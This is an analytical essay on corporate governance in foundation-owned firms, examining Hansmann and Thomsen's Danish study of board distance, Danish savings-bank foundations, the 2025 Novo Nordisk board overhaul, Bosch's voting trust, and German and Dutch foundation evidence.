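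To check whether profits had shaped the structures, Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed the index for 84 companies in 1998, five years before their main period. Later profits could not have caused a structure that already existed then. Among the 77 companies with complete data, each additional point on the 1998 index was associated with a return on assets 1.3 percentage points higher in 2003–2008, close to the main estimate. They also tested whether profitable companies tend to adopt more distant structures, and found that a return on assets 10 percentage points higher in 1998 was associated with a later score about 0.2 lower. Profits in 1998 did not predict later profits, which counts against the idea that some companies simply had a lasting advantage.

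These tests are weaker than they look, because the scores hardly ever changed. A company's 1998 score is nearly the same as its 2003 score, so the first result largely repeats the main one. It rules out profits made after 1998 as the cause of a company's score, but a success in the 1970s could still have paid for the second company and the separate office.

The negative result is also a problem for Hansmann and Thomsen's own hypothesis. If scores barely changed over time, it implies that companies with high scores were less profitable in 1998 than others of similar size and age. It is hard to see why distance would go with low profits that year and high profits a few years later. The explanation may be that a single year's accounts are erratic, but then 1998 profits are also poor evidence against reverse causation. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that averaging profits over several earlier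 years might have reversed their finding.

The most demanding test uses company fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything permanent about the company, such as a famous brand or a gifted founder. If distance raises profits, a company should earn more in years when its score on the distance index is higher. In this test, the estimate fell from 1.1 points of return per index point to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

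This result does not rule out an effect of distance, because its margin of error, about −1.9 to +2.0, includes the original estimate of 1.1. Distance scores typically differed by 1.2 points between companies but by only 0.23 within one company over the period, which was too little change for a precise estimate. Hansmann and Thomsen set the test aside because the equation as a whole explained no significant part of profits. Their claim remains unconfirmed by the method best suited to removing hidden differences between companies. A useful repeat would need a period in which many foundations reorganised their boards.

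### Is distance one thing?

The index might also obscure the effect of one feature if the others have none. The next table shows the difference in return on assets for each feature, before and after adjusting for the other five features and for size, age, industry and year.

| Feature | Simple difference (points) | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | +6.4 | +0.2 |
| Multiple companies | +3.3 | −0.5 |
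| Physical separation | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Board separation | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Charitable purpose | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Private outside owners | +0.4 | +2.0 |

The large advantage of listed companies almost vanishes, and the advantage of foundations with several companies becomes a slight disadvantage. Only the figure for private outside owners differs significantly from zero, and only at the 10 percent level. Board separation is also significant at the 10 percent level in a separate test that keeps the other five features together as a shortened index. The shortened index remains at least weakly significant whichever feature Hansmann and Thomsen remove, and they conclude that the combination matters more than any single feature.

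The six features could reveal more together than each does alone if they are all weak signs of the same underlying trait. They should then tend to occur together, but in this sample they often don't. Only seven of the 15 pairs of features are positively correlated, though one of the other eight could not have been, because listed and privately held outside shares exclude each other. Board separation, a stock market listing, several companies and a separate address tend to go together. Private outside owners and a general charitable purpose do not belong to that group, yet private outside ownership has the clearest effect of its own. The index may therefore be adding up separate things, such as a watchful minority shareholder in one company and a detached board in another.

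Later evidence contradicts the index's use of listed shares as a point in a firm's favour. Schröder and Thomsen compared foundation-owned firms worldwide and found that listed firms did worse than unlisted ones. They had expected the opposite, because outside investors would watch the managers. They suspect that pressure for short-term earnings weakens the foundation's long-term focus, and the listed firms did invest less. The evidence on charity is more favourable to the index. Firms owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins than firms whose foundations also support the founder's family. However, the Danish index draws a different contrast, since a foundation for medical research and one with no charitable purpose both score zero.

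Private minority shareholders have money at stake and can ask awkward questions. If they explain much of the result, a foundation that separates its board from the company but owns all of the company would gain less than its score suggests. Return on assets was highest, at 9.9 percent, where the foundation held between half and three-quarters of the company's capital, and was only 3.7 percent where it held all of it.

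### Who replaces the chief executive?

Profits measure oversight indirectly. A captured board would be most reluctant to use its influence to remove a failing chief executive, so Hansmann and Thomsen recorded whether the name of each company's chief executive changed from one year to the next. About 6.5 percent of the chief executives changed each year, compared with 17 percent in one American study they cite.

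Each point on the index multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6, which would raise a yearly chance of 6.5 percent to roughly 10 percent. The connection was stronger when the company had done badly. An additional point multiplied the odds by an estimated 2.1 after a year with a zero return on assets, but by 1.4 after a year with a 10 percent return. This difference was significant at the 10 percent level.

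Of the study's results, this one comes closest to showing oversight, because it links the foundation's structure to something a board does. It also fits the earlier finding that Danish foundation-owned firms lose more managers after a loss. But the sample contained only about 40 changes of chief executive. Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from voluntary departures and, without the executives' ages, could not identify likely retirements.

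### Less lobbying, or a stronger sense of duty?

One explanation is that distance protects directors from co-optation, Hansmann and Thomsen's term for capture by the company's managers. Managers lobby for their projects and select the information that reaches the board. Directors who helped draw up a plan are slow to admit that it has failed. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that organisations work better when one group proposes and carries out decisions and another approves and checks them. A separate foundation board adds another check, further from the managers. Hansmann and Thomsen also cite a study of multinational companies by Carlin, Charlton and Mayer, in which subsidiaries earned more on their investments when they were further from the parent company and when outsiders held more of their shares.

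Alternatively, distance may change what directors want. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's identity economics treats people's goals as partly a product of their roles. On this view, directors who meet in their own office, acting as the owner of a company that others run, are more likely to think of themselves as the founder's heirs and to feel ashamed if the company declines. Hansmann and Thomsen noticed that foundation directors often described their task in the terms of the founder's charter. The composition of the boards may help, because stable groups of similar people can maintain strong shared norms, though they can also slide into groupthink. Of the directors, 99 percent were Danish, and they had served for 9.8 years on average, compared with 6.8 years at other listed Danish companies.

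Hansmann and Thomsen's data cannot separate these explanations, because both predict the same results. A director who hears less lobbying and a director with a stronger sense of duty would both demand better profits and replace a failing chief executive sooner. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to observe how often managers approach directors, or what directors think their job is. They could also compare companies whose founders are famous with companies whose founders are forgotten, but the study did not measure founders' reputations.

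Hansmann and Thomsen have changed how they describe the virtual owner, while their findings have stayed much the same. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) called the combined measure "managerial distance" and compared the directors to profit-seeking outside owners. By 2018, they described the virtual owner as someone who sees the company as its founder would. An outside investor and a founder can want very different things, for example when a buyer offers a high price for the company.

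Hansmann and Thomsen prefer identification to explain why foundation-owned firms do well in general. Freedom from lobbying can explain why some foundations oversee their companies better than others, but not why directors with no financial stake oversee them at all. Loyalty to a founder would explain that. The reasoning is sound, but it goes beyond what they tested. Their sample has no investor-owned companies, so it cannot show why foundation-owned firms do as well as investor-owned ones. It also cannot rule out that any holding company, nonprofit or not, would improve oversight by adding a second board. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt this because a foundation's directors have no shareholders above them and so feel more like owners.

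People may also have to work at staying loyal to a charter. *Governed by Who We Are*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg on how people in foundation-owned firms understand their role, concludes that alignment with the purpose takes continuous effort and is not simply inherited from the founder. If so, separate boards give directors a chance to think like guardians of the purpose but don't ensure that they will.

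The findings differ from those for ordinary companies, where research has generally not linked independent directors to better performance. One possible reason is that ordinary companies used to choose the boards that suited them, and regulation later pushed them towards the same model, so comparing companies could reveal little in either period. Hansmann and Thomsen also suggest that foundation directors are independent in a stronger sense, since nobody can remove them for an unpopular decision, although the same security protects a director whom the managers have already won over.

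For a foundation whose purpose goes beyond profit, the value of distance depends on which explanation is right. Distance should help a board defend any purpose if it works by keeping lobbying out. If it works through loyalty to a founder, it will protect whatever the founder cared about, and may do little where no admired founder exists. Hansmann and Thomsen measured only commercial results. They even add a point to their index for outside shareholders because these push the board towards profit, which is the pressure a board has to resist in a socially oriented firm. A high score therefore doesn't show that a Danish foundation, or OpenAI's nonprofit, is faithful to its mission.

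### The savings banks that chose their own overseers

Danish law left almost no distance between the boards of the savings-bank foundations it allowed from 1988 and the banks they owned. To become a listed company, a cooperative savings association gave its assets to a new foundation, which set up a company to run the bank and sold a minority of the shares to the public. The foundation kept control and was supposed to act as the bank's responsible owner.

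But Danish law reversed the usual order of appointment. The bank's board appointed more than half of the foundation's board and had to choose them from its own members. The bank's chairman also had to sit on the foundation's board. The bank's directors thus held a majority on the board that elected them, and the public shareholders were too few to outvote the foundation.

Only six of the 17 converted banks survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and a public scandal followed. In June 2011, the Danish parliament abolished the requirement. A bank's board may no longer appoint or make up the majority of its foundation's board, and the bank's chairman may not chair the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen report that legislators had already seen preliminary results from the two researchers' work, so the reform is not independent support for their findings.

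Hansmann and Thomsen left the banks out of their statistics, mainly because bank accounts are hard to compare with those of industrial companies. The story fits their view of board overlap but cannot establish it. All the converted banks, including the six that survived, were subject to the same rule, so there is no group of similar banks with separate boards to compare them with. Hansmann and Thomsen also don't report how many of the other 11 collapsed and how many merged with another bank, or what proportion of ordinary Danish banks disappeared over the same two decades.

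Banks are fragile for reasons that have little to do with foundations. They borrow most of the money they lend, so losses that an industrial company could absorb may wipe out a bank's capital. The associations that converted may also have been the ones keenest to raise money and expand, which would have made them riskier from the start. Hansmann and Thomsen point to another difference. Parliament created the legal form for these foundations, and the associations had a long record of mediocre performance, so their directors had no celebrated entrepreneur to live up to. On that account, the problem was the lack of a founder, while the appointment rule suggests that the bank's directors had taken over their own supervision. All 17 banks lacked a founder and had this appointment rule.

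The 2011 reform offers a better test than the bank failures. Researchers could compare how lending risk changed at the surviving foundation-owned banks after their foundations' boards became more independent with how it changed at other Danish banks of similar size. If risk fell only at the foundation-owned banks, that would suggest separation improved oversight, because the reform changed who sat on the foundations' boards but could not give the banks a founder.

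## What happens when a company's former managers control its votes?

The law required the Danish savings banks to choose most of their own overseers. A company's managers can be in a similar position without such a law if a retired chief executive joins the foundation's board and later leads it.

This happened at Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. Lars Rebien Sørensen was its chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He joined the board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2017 and has chaired it since 2018. In 2025 the foundation pressed for a new chief executive and then disagreed with the company's board over how many directors to replace. Seven directors left, and on 14 November Sørensen became chair of the company as well.

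### The distance that existed before 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter reserves some board seats for insiders. According to the foundation's *FAQ* on its governance, two of the seven members elected under the charter must have experience from the Novo companies, two must have a background in medicine or natural science, and two must know business but be independent of the group. Sitting members elect the new ones, and employees elect three more.

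The main safeguard was at the company level, where the foundation aims for independent boards with an independent chair. The foundation holds its shares through a wholly owned company, Novo Holdings, which normally nominates only two directors at Novo Nordisk. Helge Lund, who chaired Novo Nordisk until November 2025, came from outside the company and also chaired the oil company BP until that year.

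This distance once worked against Sørensen himself. As chief executive in 2004, he wanted to merge Novo Nordisk with the Swiss drug company Serono, which could have moved the headquarters to Switzerland. The foundation blocked the deal to keep the company Danish, and Sørensen "was furious", the business historian Kurt Jacobsen told Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick of Reuters.

Formal tests of independence are poor at detecting a former manager's influence. Under the Danish code for foundations, people are non-independent if they were executives of the foundation or a major subsidiary within the past three years. Sørensen's 16 years as chief executive stopped counting against his independence at the end of 2019. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025 classes him as non-independent, but only because he chaired Novo Holdings and then Novo Nordisk. Three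 years may be long enough for loyalty to old colleagues to fade, but it is too short if the company is still carrying out the former chief executive's plans. A person close to Novo told Reuters that its shift from diabetes to obesity dated from Sørensen's time in charge.

### How the foundation and the company's board fell out

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and briefly became Europe's most valuable company, worth $615 billion in June 2024. By May 2025 it had lost more than half of that value. Its rival Eli Lilly had taken much of the US market, where pharmacies were also selling cheap copies of the drug.

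That month the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The foundation had started the discussion. The Novo Nordisk Foundation reported in *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* that it had asked for more seats on the company's board and had raised the need for a faster change of chief executive. Sørensen joined the board as an observer without a vote and was to become a full member in March 2026. He later acknowledged that the board had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen.

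The board chose Mike Doustdar, the head of the company's international operations, although people who spoke to Reuters had expected Sørensen to push for the first outsider to run the company. Doustdar took over in August and in September announced about 9,000 job cuts in a workforce of 78,400.

The split became public on 21 October. In a statement from Novo Nordisk (2025), Lund said the board had proposed adding selected skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation controlled the votes, the board called an extraordinary shareholders' meeting. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five other directors would not stand for re-election.

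The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) agreed that the dispute was about the extent of the change, and added that the company could not wait for the annual meeting in March. Sørensen was blunter with analysts and reporters, accusing the old board of being too slow to see how the American market was changing and of letting the company hire far too many people. Hipwell and Parker (2025) reported in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* that he called the resulting layoffs "a huge failure". When an analyst described the intervention as a bit of a coup, Sørensen rejected the word. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* also quotes him as saying that the foundation had not wished for the resignations and did not want this kind of governance in future.

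Lund later broadened his account, telling shareholders in November that the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles" (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*). In the remarks that Reuters quoted, he did not say which principles. If the foundation only wanted different directors, it was using an ordinary right of a majority owner, but demanding an ongoing say in the company's decisions would have been a larger change.

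The urgency argument is weaker than the scope argument. The extraordinary meeting took place 19 weeks before the annual one, at which Sørensen was due to join the board anyway. Most of the new expertise didn't arrive early either. Mikael Dolsten, a former head of research at Pfizer, withdrew for personal reasons the day before the vote, and the two drug industry executives who replaced him didn't join until March 2026. The foundation's main gains in November were the departure of the old directors and a new chair.

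The dispute also divided the owner's own board. Poulsen, a director the owner trusted, sat on the boards of both Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk. He gave up both seats and left with the company's side. Outsiders can't tell whether he found the company's case more convincing or had grown close to the people he was supposed to watch.

### A vote the foundation could not lose

The foundation held about 28 percent of the share capital and 77 percent of the votes. This is slightly more than its A shares alone would give it, which suggests it also owned B shares worth about 4 percent of the capital.

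Several large investors objected to one person chairing both bodies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 percent in June, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, opposed the appointment. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board*.

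Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025) reported that the new board nevertheless won more than 90 percent approval. We can't tell much from that figure about what other shareholders thought, because it depends on how many of them voted. If they had all voted, the foundation, with 77 percent of the votes, would have needed more than half of theirs to reach 90 percent. But if they had cast only a third of their votes, the foundation's share of the total would have been 77 / (77 + 7.7), or 91 percent, so the board would have passed 90 percent even if all of them had voted against it.

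Not all investors were hostile. Lars Hytting of the Danish firm ArthaScope, which holds Novo shares, compared the purge in October to a break-up in which one partner cuts off all contact. In November he told Reuters that work the company had neglected for years was now getting done almost at once. When a *Financial Times* reporter asked Sørensen whether the foundation's power might scare off other shareholders, he said he hoped not and pointed out that he owned shares himself, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*.

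The changes left the three levels of the group with these chairs:

| Body | Chair before 14 November 2025 | Chair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Lars Rebien Sørensen | Lars Rebien Sørensen |
| Novo Holdings | Lars Rebien Sørensen | Lars Green |
| Novo Nordisk | Helge Lund | Lars Rebien Sørensen |

Sørensen gave up the middle post to avoid chairing all three. Green also comes from inside the group. According to Novo Holdings (2025), he joined Novo Nordisk in 1992, reached its executive management in 2017, and was later finance chief of its sister company Novozymes, now called Novonesis. So Sørensen and Green meet the charter's requirement for two foundation members with experience in the group, and together they chair every level of it.

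Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent after the November meeting. One was the vice chair, Cees de Jong, who also chairs Novonesis, another company the foundation controls. The foundation considers him independent under the Danish code's definition. That seems correct, but it shows how little the definition requires.

### What has followed in 2026

The board has since become more mixed. At the annual meeting in March, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors (Novo Nordisk, 2026): Jan van de Winkel, who runs the biotechnology company Genmab; Ramona Sequeira, formerly of the drugmaker Takeda; and Helena Saxon, a former finance chief of the Swedish holding company Investor. If all three count as independent, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors are now independent. Poul Weihrauch, chief executive of the confectionery company Mars,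 became an observer.

As chair, Sørensen has done more than supervise. After the meeting he told Jacobsen and Fick of Reuters that the company should think of the people it serves more as customers than as patients. He also talked about which disease areas it might enter and what kinds of companies it might buy. A chair may speak about strategy, but one who helps set it is badly placed to judge it later on the owner's behalf.

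Management has changed almost as much as the board. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, count eight members of the executive team who have left or announced their departure since spring 2025. The latest is the finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, who leaves at the end of 2026 after 27 years at the company.

The business results are mixed so far. In February, Novo Nordisk warned that sales and earnings could fall by 5 to 13 percent in 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk nominates 2 industry vets to board in latest leadership shake-up*. The company raised its forecast later in the year, according to the list of recent events in Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). These forecasts are of little use for judging the change of control, because the new board inherited the price cuts behind the February warning and new drugs take far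 longer than a year to develop.

### An alert owner or a returning manager?

On one reading, the foundation acted as critics of the model say such owners never do, by replacing the people responsible when its company was losing ground to a competitor. The intervention fitted the foundation's purpose, since the first of its objectives is to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business. A foundation captured by current managers would have protected Jørgensen, and would hardly have overseen the departure of most of the executive team. Four of the foundation's seven charter-elected members also counted as independent under the code's test, and the foundation reported that its board had fully endorsed Sørensen's move to the company's board in May.

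According to Quartr's summary of the November meeting, the outgoing directors pointed to a good record over a longer period, with the company's market value doubling since 2020, sales rising 129 percent and operating profit rising 137 percent. The foundation also bears some responsibility for the board it criticised. It held 77 percent of the votes, so nobody could have become a shareholder-elected director without its support, and Sørensen had led the foundation for seven years.

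On the other reading, a former chief executive used the foundation's votes to regain control of the company. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Chairman's Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who's in Charge* (2025) portrays him as having controlled it from behind the scenes for almost a decade. If so, the foundation and the company were already close before 2025, and he was partly responsible for the old board's slowness. But there is little public evidence of such long-standing control, and the company's initial resistance to removing Jørgensen counts against it.

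Replacing Lund fits both readings, which differ mainly over the choice of his successor. The foundation could have chosen another outsider, and Sørensen himself told analysts that the two sides had not disagreed about strategy or execution since Doustdar's arrival. The foundation says that the company needed a chair with deep knowledge of Novo Nordisk and the drug industry, and that this was a temporary exception to its own principle. This is a reasonable argument for putting Sørensen on the board, which he was joining anyway. It is a less persuasive argument for letting him keep the foundation's chair at the same time, because he could have stepped aside there until his work at the company was finished.

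If Doustdar's plan fails, the company's chair ought to tell the owner, and the owner ought to ask whether the chair is part of the problem. Sørensen now chairs both the company and the foundation that controls it. The foundation does have a procedure for reviewing its chair. Its board elects the chair every year by simple majority, and members leave the room when the others discuss them. But the other members would depend on Sørensen for much of what they know about the company, and he also chairs the committee that nominates them for re-election.

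Counting shared directors would miss this problem. Of the ten members listed on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board* page, updated after staff elections in May 2026, only Sørensen also sits on Novo Nordisk's board. Firms with such a small overlap had the highest profits in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, but here the one shared director chairs both boards.

Several facts that may become public would help to decide between the readings.

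| Question | Would suggest an alert owner | Would suggest a returning manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who first asked for change? | Independent foundation members, after the company ignored earlier warnings | Sørensen, with the others following |
| What happens to the double role? | He leaves the company's chair by late 2028 and an outsider succeeds him | He stays longer, or a close associate succeeds him |
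| Which past decisions does the board re-examine? | All of them, including those from before 2017 | Only those of his successors |
| Does the foundation ever refuse the company's chair anything? | Yes, as it did over Serono | No |

The succession is the clearest of these tests because it has a date. Sørensen has promised to stay for two to three years and said he would like to make himself redundant as quickly as possible. The foundation also requires members to retire at 75, and its guidelines advise against serving for more than 12 years. Sørensen was born in 1954 and joined in 2017, so he reaches both limits in 2029. The exception is unlikely to last long, but before it ends he may have helped choose the leaders of both boards.

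### A small circle of candidates

Even a foundation that wants an outsider may struggle to find one in a small country. Sten Scheibye, for example, came from outside Novo Nordisk but was an insider among Danish foundations. He ran the medical company Coloplast before he chaired, at different times, both Novo Nordisk and its foundation. He also chaired two other Danish foundations (Grønnemann, 2026, *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*).

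In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation, a controlling foundation with a large stake in the drugmaker Lundbeck, chose Knudsen as its next head. B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026) reports that he starts on 1 January, the day after he leaves Novo Nordisk. Jæger's *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (2026) reports that a month earlier Lundbeck had announced that its next chair would be Jørgensen, the chief executive whom Novo Nordisk had removed. Two men who ran Novo Nordisk together will therefore lead Lundbeck's board and the Lundbeck Foundation. Green, the chair of Novo Holdings, already sits on Lundbeck's board.

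Some of these people also hold positions in the bodies that set and study the rules. Green is vice chair of the Danish Committee on Corporate Governance, whose definition of independence the foundation applies to de Jong. Sørensen is an adjunct professor at Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance, where Thomsen's research group is based.

None of this is evidence of misconduct. Few people have run a global drug company, and Lundbeck can clearly use the experience of two who have. Jørgensen's new post also shows that a dismissal doesn't have to end a career, which should make boards less reluctant to dismiss people. But the formal tests cover only ties between a person and one group of companies, not ties between people who serve together on several boards. A director who challenges a colleague at one foundation may need that colleague's support for a post at another.

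### Bosch's answer: separate the votes from the money

The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung owns about 94 percent of Bosch, the German maker of car parts, tools and household appliances, but casts no votes. A separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, holds most of the votes. Under the founder's will, its task is to secure the company's long-term existence and, above all, its financial independence.

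In 1964 the founder's family still held all of Bosch's shares, and it then gradually transferred nearly all of them to charitable bodies. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) describes the last step, in which the family gave up a stake of about 7.4 percent. It kept 0.001 percent of the shares with about 7 percent of the votes. Its share of the votes is thus about 7,000 times its share of the capital, whereas for Novo Nordisk's A shares the ratio is about three. The family gets almost no dividends from this holding and can't outvote the Industrietreuhand, which has up to 93 percent of the votes.

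The usual justification is that a charity should not run a business. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that transferring the votes separates the two activities. It quotes Hans L. Merkle, who led the company in 1972, as arguing that the foundation could then work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. The separation protects the charity from commercial pressure, but it also protects the company's managers from the charity, which may be why the idea appealed to Merkle as chief executive.

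Former Bosch managers and outsiders cast the votes. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, the managing partner of the Industrietreuhand, was Bosch's finance chief and deputy chief executive until the end of 2021. He also chairs the company's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. His predecessor in both posts, Franz Fehrenbach, was a former Bosch chief executive. Bosch has therefore long had the same person lead the Industrietreuhand and chair the supervisory board, a combination that Novo Nordisk's owner treats as a temporary exception.

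The partners who recently joined or left the Industrietreuhand were outsiders. In 2025 Bosch announced that Renate Köcher, who runs an opinion research institute, was leaving both the Industrietreuhand and the supervisory board. Gerd Chrzanowski, the head of the Schwarz retail group, replaced her in the Industrietreuhand, and Martina Merz, who had spent about half of her nearly 30 years in the car industry at Bosch, replaced her on the supervisory board. Chrzanowski left after a year because Schwarz and Bosch were increasingly active in the same businesses. Bosch named Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto, to succeed him from April 2026.

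Chrzanowski's departure shows that the Industrietreuhand takes conflicts of interest with another company seriously, but Bosch does not treat a past career in its own management as the same kind of conflict. Bosch's two announcements name four past or present partners, of whom only Asenkerschbaumer made his career at Bosch. But they don't list all the members or identify who selected the newcomers, so they don't show how many of the votes former managers influence. If the partners choose their own successors, the Industrietreuhand has the same weakness as any self-electing board.

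In September 2025 Bosch announced that it would cut about 13,000 jobs, mainly in its car-parts business in Germany. The cuts are compatible with a mandate to keep the company alive and financially independent, but they are also what management wanted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Industrietreuhand examined the plan closely or simply accepted it, unless its partners disclose what alternatives they considered or what they demanded of the executives. Like the layoffs at Novo Nordisk, the cuts do suggest that control by former managers doesn't prevent a company from making painful decisions.

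Separating votes from dividends removes several dangers. The foundation's directors can't force the company to pay for their favourite projects, and grant seekers gain nothing by lobbying for business decisions. An investor can't buy control from the foundation, since it has no votes to sell. The people who vote have no claim on the dividends, so they have little reason to strip the company for cash.

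The drawback is that nobody with a strong interest in the dividends can demand them. If Bosch earned 100 million euros and paid out 5 million, the foundation would receive 4.7 million and could not vote for more. Novo Nordisk's owner needs money for its medical grants and has the votes to insist on it. The people who control Bosch's votes are responsible only for the company's survival and independence, and managers can defend almost any retained profit or expansion as serving those goals. Separating the votes from the dividends therefore leaves Bosch open to capture by managers, especially former managers who sincerely believe that what suits the company is what the founder wanted. The Bosch family holds the only other votes, and its 7 percent lets it object but is too small to block a decision.

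## Do founding families keep control through the foundation?

The Bosch family gave up nearly all of its dividends and kept a small share of the votes. Most Danish founding families have less formal power than that, since about half of the large foundations no longer have family ties. Hansmann and Thomsen found at least one relative on the foundation's board in 45 percent of their observations. Relatives hold about a tenth of all seats on boards that average six members, or about 1.3 seats at each foundation that has any relatives on its board. One or two relatives can't outvote the rest of a six-member board, though the other directors may defer to someone with the founder's name.

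### Relatives and profits

Companies whose foundations had a relative of the founder on the board earned a return on assets 2.5 percentage points higher than otherwise similar companies, a difference equal to half the sample's average return. The comparison controlled for the Foundation Governance Index, so the degree of separation between the foundation and company boards doesn't fully explain the gap.

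Hansmann and Thomsen counted only directors who shared the founder's surname, which leaves out many married daughters and their children. The measure would miss Ane Mærsk Mc-Kinney Uggla, for example, a granddaughter of Maersk's founder, A.P. Møller, who has chaired the foundation that controls the shipping group. Such omissions put some family-influenced companies in the comparison group, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

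But the gap may be due to the foundation's age rather than the relatives. A young foundation is more likely to have the founder's children on its board, and its company may still be benefiting from the founder's own work. Hansmann and Thomsen adjusted for the age of the company but not for the age of the foundation. They also couldn't compare a company before and after a relative left, because family presence didn't change at any company during the five years.

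Block, Jarchow and colleagues studied the family's role in more detail in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (2020). They identified 372 companies owned wholly or partly by foundations, but only 136 had usable accounts, since German law lets smaller companies keep their income statements private. Of these, 106 were owned by charitable foundations and 30 by family foundations, which pay their income to the founder's relatives. For each company, Block and colleagues averaged profits over 2006–2016 and recorded whether it was listed and whether a relative of the founder sat on the company's own management or supervisory board.

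The table sets their results beside the Danish one. The ranges are 95 percent margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in return on assets (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark: relative on the foundation's board | +2.5 | +0.1 to +4.8 |
| Germany: family foundation instead of a charitable one | +3.0 | +0.6 to +5.4 |
| Germany: relative on the company's boards | +2.5 | −0.1 to +5.0 |
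| Germany: listed instead of unlisted | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.5 |

Block and colleagues found no clear effect from a stock market listing, though they had expected one to help. They attribute the advantage of family foundations to the relatives' motives and experience. In a family foundation, the relatives who oversee the managers also receive the dividends, whereas directors of charitable foundations often come from the social sector and know less about business.

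If they are right, the result supports ordinary agency theory but provides little evidence about capture. Relatives who take money from a family foundation are its lawful beneficiaries, and the foundation has no charitable purpose for them to neglect. Relatives on the company's boards are more relevant because they were about as common under charitable foundations as under family ones. But the result for them is significant only at the 10 percent level, and their presence made no difference to profit per euro of sales.

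Selection could produce both German results. Block and colleagues point out that owners of weaker companies may prefer a charitable foundation, and that perhaps only the most capable relatives choose to work in a company they can't inherit. A German family foundation has to pay a substitute for inheritance tax, and a charitable one doesn't, so families may choose the family foundation mainly when they expect the company to earn a lot.

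In the German sample, companies owned by family foundations had profit margins 4.8 percentage points higher than those owned by charitable foundations. This also conflicts with Schröder and Thomsen's worldwide study, in which the charitable foundations' companies had higher margins. The worldwide sample contained only listed companies, while just 23 of the 136 German companies were listed, but nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results.

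Some founders choose a foundation to keep their relatives from running the company. According to Block and colleagues, Horst Brandstätter of the toy maker Playmobil gave his shares to a foundation because he did not trust his son to run the company. Block and colleagues argue that a foundation can filter out incompetent relatives, because relatives without shares can't insist on a job. This works only if people outside the family control the appointments.

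### Dutch foundations that guard the managers

Research on the Netherlands is much more negative, but it mostly concerns a different kind of foundation. Unlike the typical Danish foundation, many Dutch foundations were not given a fortune by their founder, and they hold the votes attached to shares that other people paid for.

*Takeover defenses and IPO firm value in the Netherlands* (Roosenboom and van der Goot, 2003) examined 111 companies that listed on the Amsterdam stock exchange between 1984 and 1999. More than 90 percent had at least one defence against takeover. In 50 companies, a foundation friendly to the managers held priority shares, which gave it special powers such as control over board appointments. In 32, a trust office held the voting shares and issued certificates that paid dividends but carried no vote. Most members of a trust office's board had to be outsiders, but these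 outsiders were often on good terms with the managers.

Investors paid less for companies that used certificates. These companies' ratio of market value to book value was about 41 percent lower, after adjusting for size, profitability, growth and other differences. Roosenboom and van der Goot conclude that managers used these defences to protect private benefits at other owners' expense. They observed the discount but not the benefits, so their study is more direct evidence that investors feared this behaviour than that it happened.

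The study also can't separate managers from families, because its measure of management ownership includes shares held by managers' relatives. Managers and their relatives together owned an average of 44 percent before the flotation. The 48 companies with a founder still in management used slightly fewer defences, perhaps because a founder with a large stake has less need of them.

The supermarket group Ahold shows how a family's defences can pass to the company's managers. De Jong, DeJong and colleagues (2005) describe in *Royal Ahold* how the Heijn family controlled the company for a century, in later years with only a small block of shares and the protections Dutch law allowed. They returned to the case in *Investor relations, reputational bonding, and corporate governance* (2007). Professional managers took over in 1989. When they raised money from large investors, the investors received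 certificates and a foundation kept the votes.

At the 1997 shareholders' meeting, this foundation cast 63 percent of the votes. Its chairman explained that its board had decided beforehand to support every proposal from management. The foundation would have had only 19 percent if all shareholders had attended, and Ahold later cut that to 6 percent to match the money invested in the shares. The cut came too late to protect shareholders. The managers bought 97 companies between 1989 and 2003, and an accounting scandal in 2003 destroyed most of what shareholders had gained since the family's departure.

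De Jong and colleagues blame a lack of oversight. The family had monitored the managers, and after it left, the investors who might have taken over that role had no votes. This partly supports the view that relatives are useful guardians. However, Ab Heijn, the last family chief executive, played a very passive part on the supervisory board from 1990 to 1997, during the years of rapid expansion. The family had also relied on the same kind of defences that later protected its successors.

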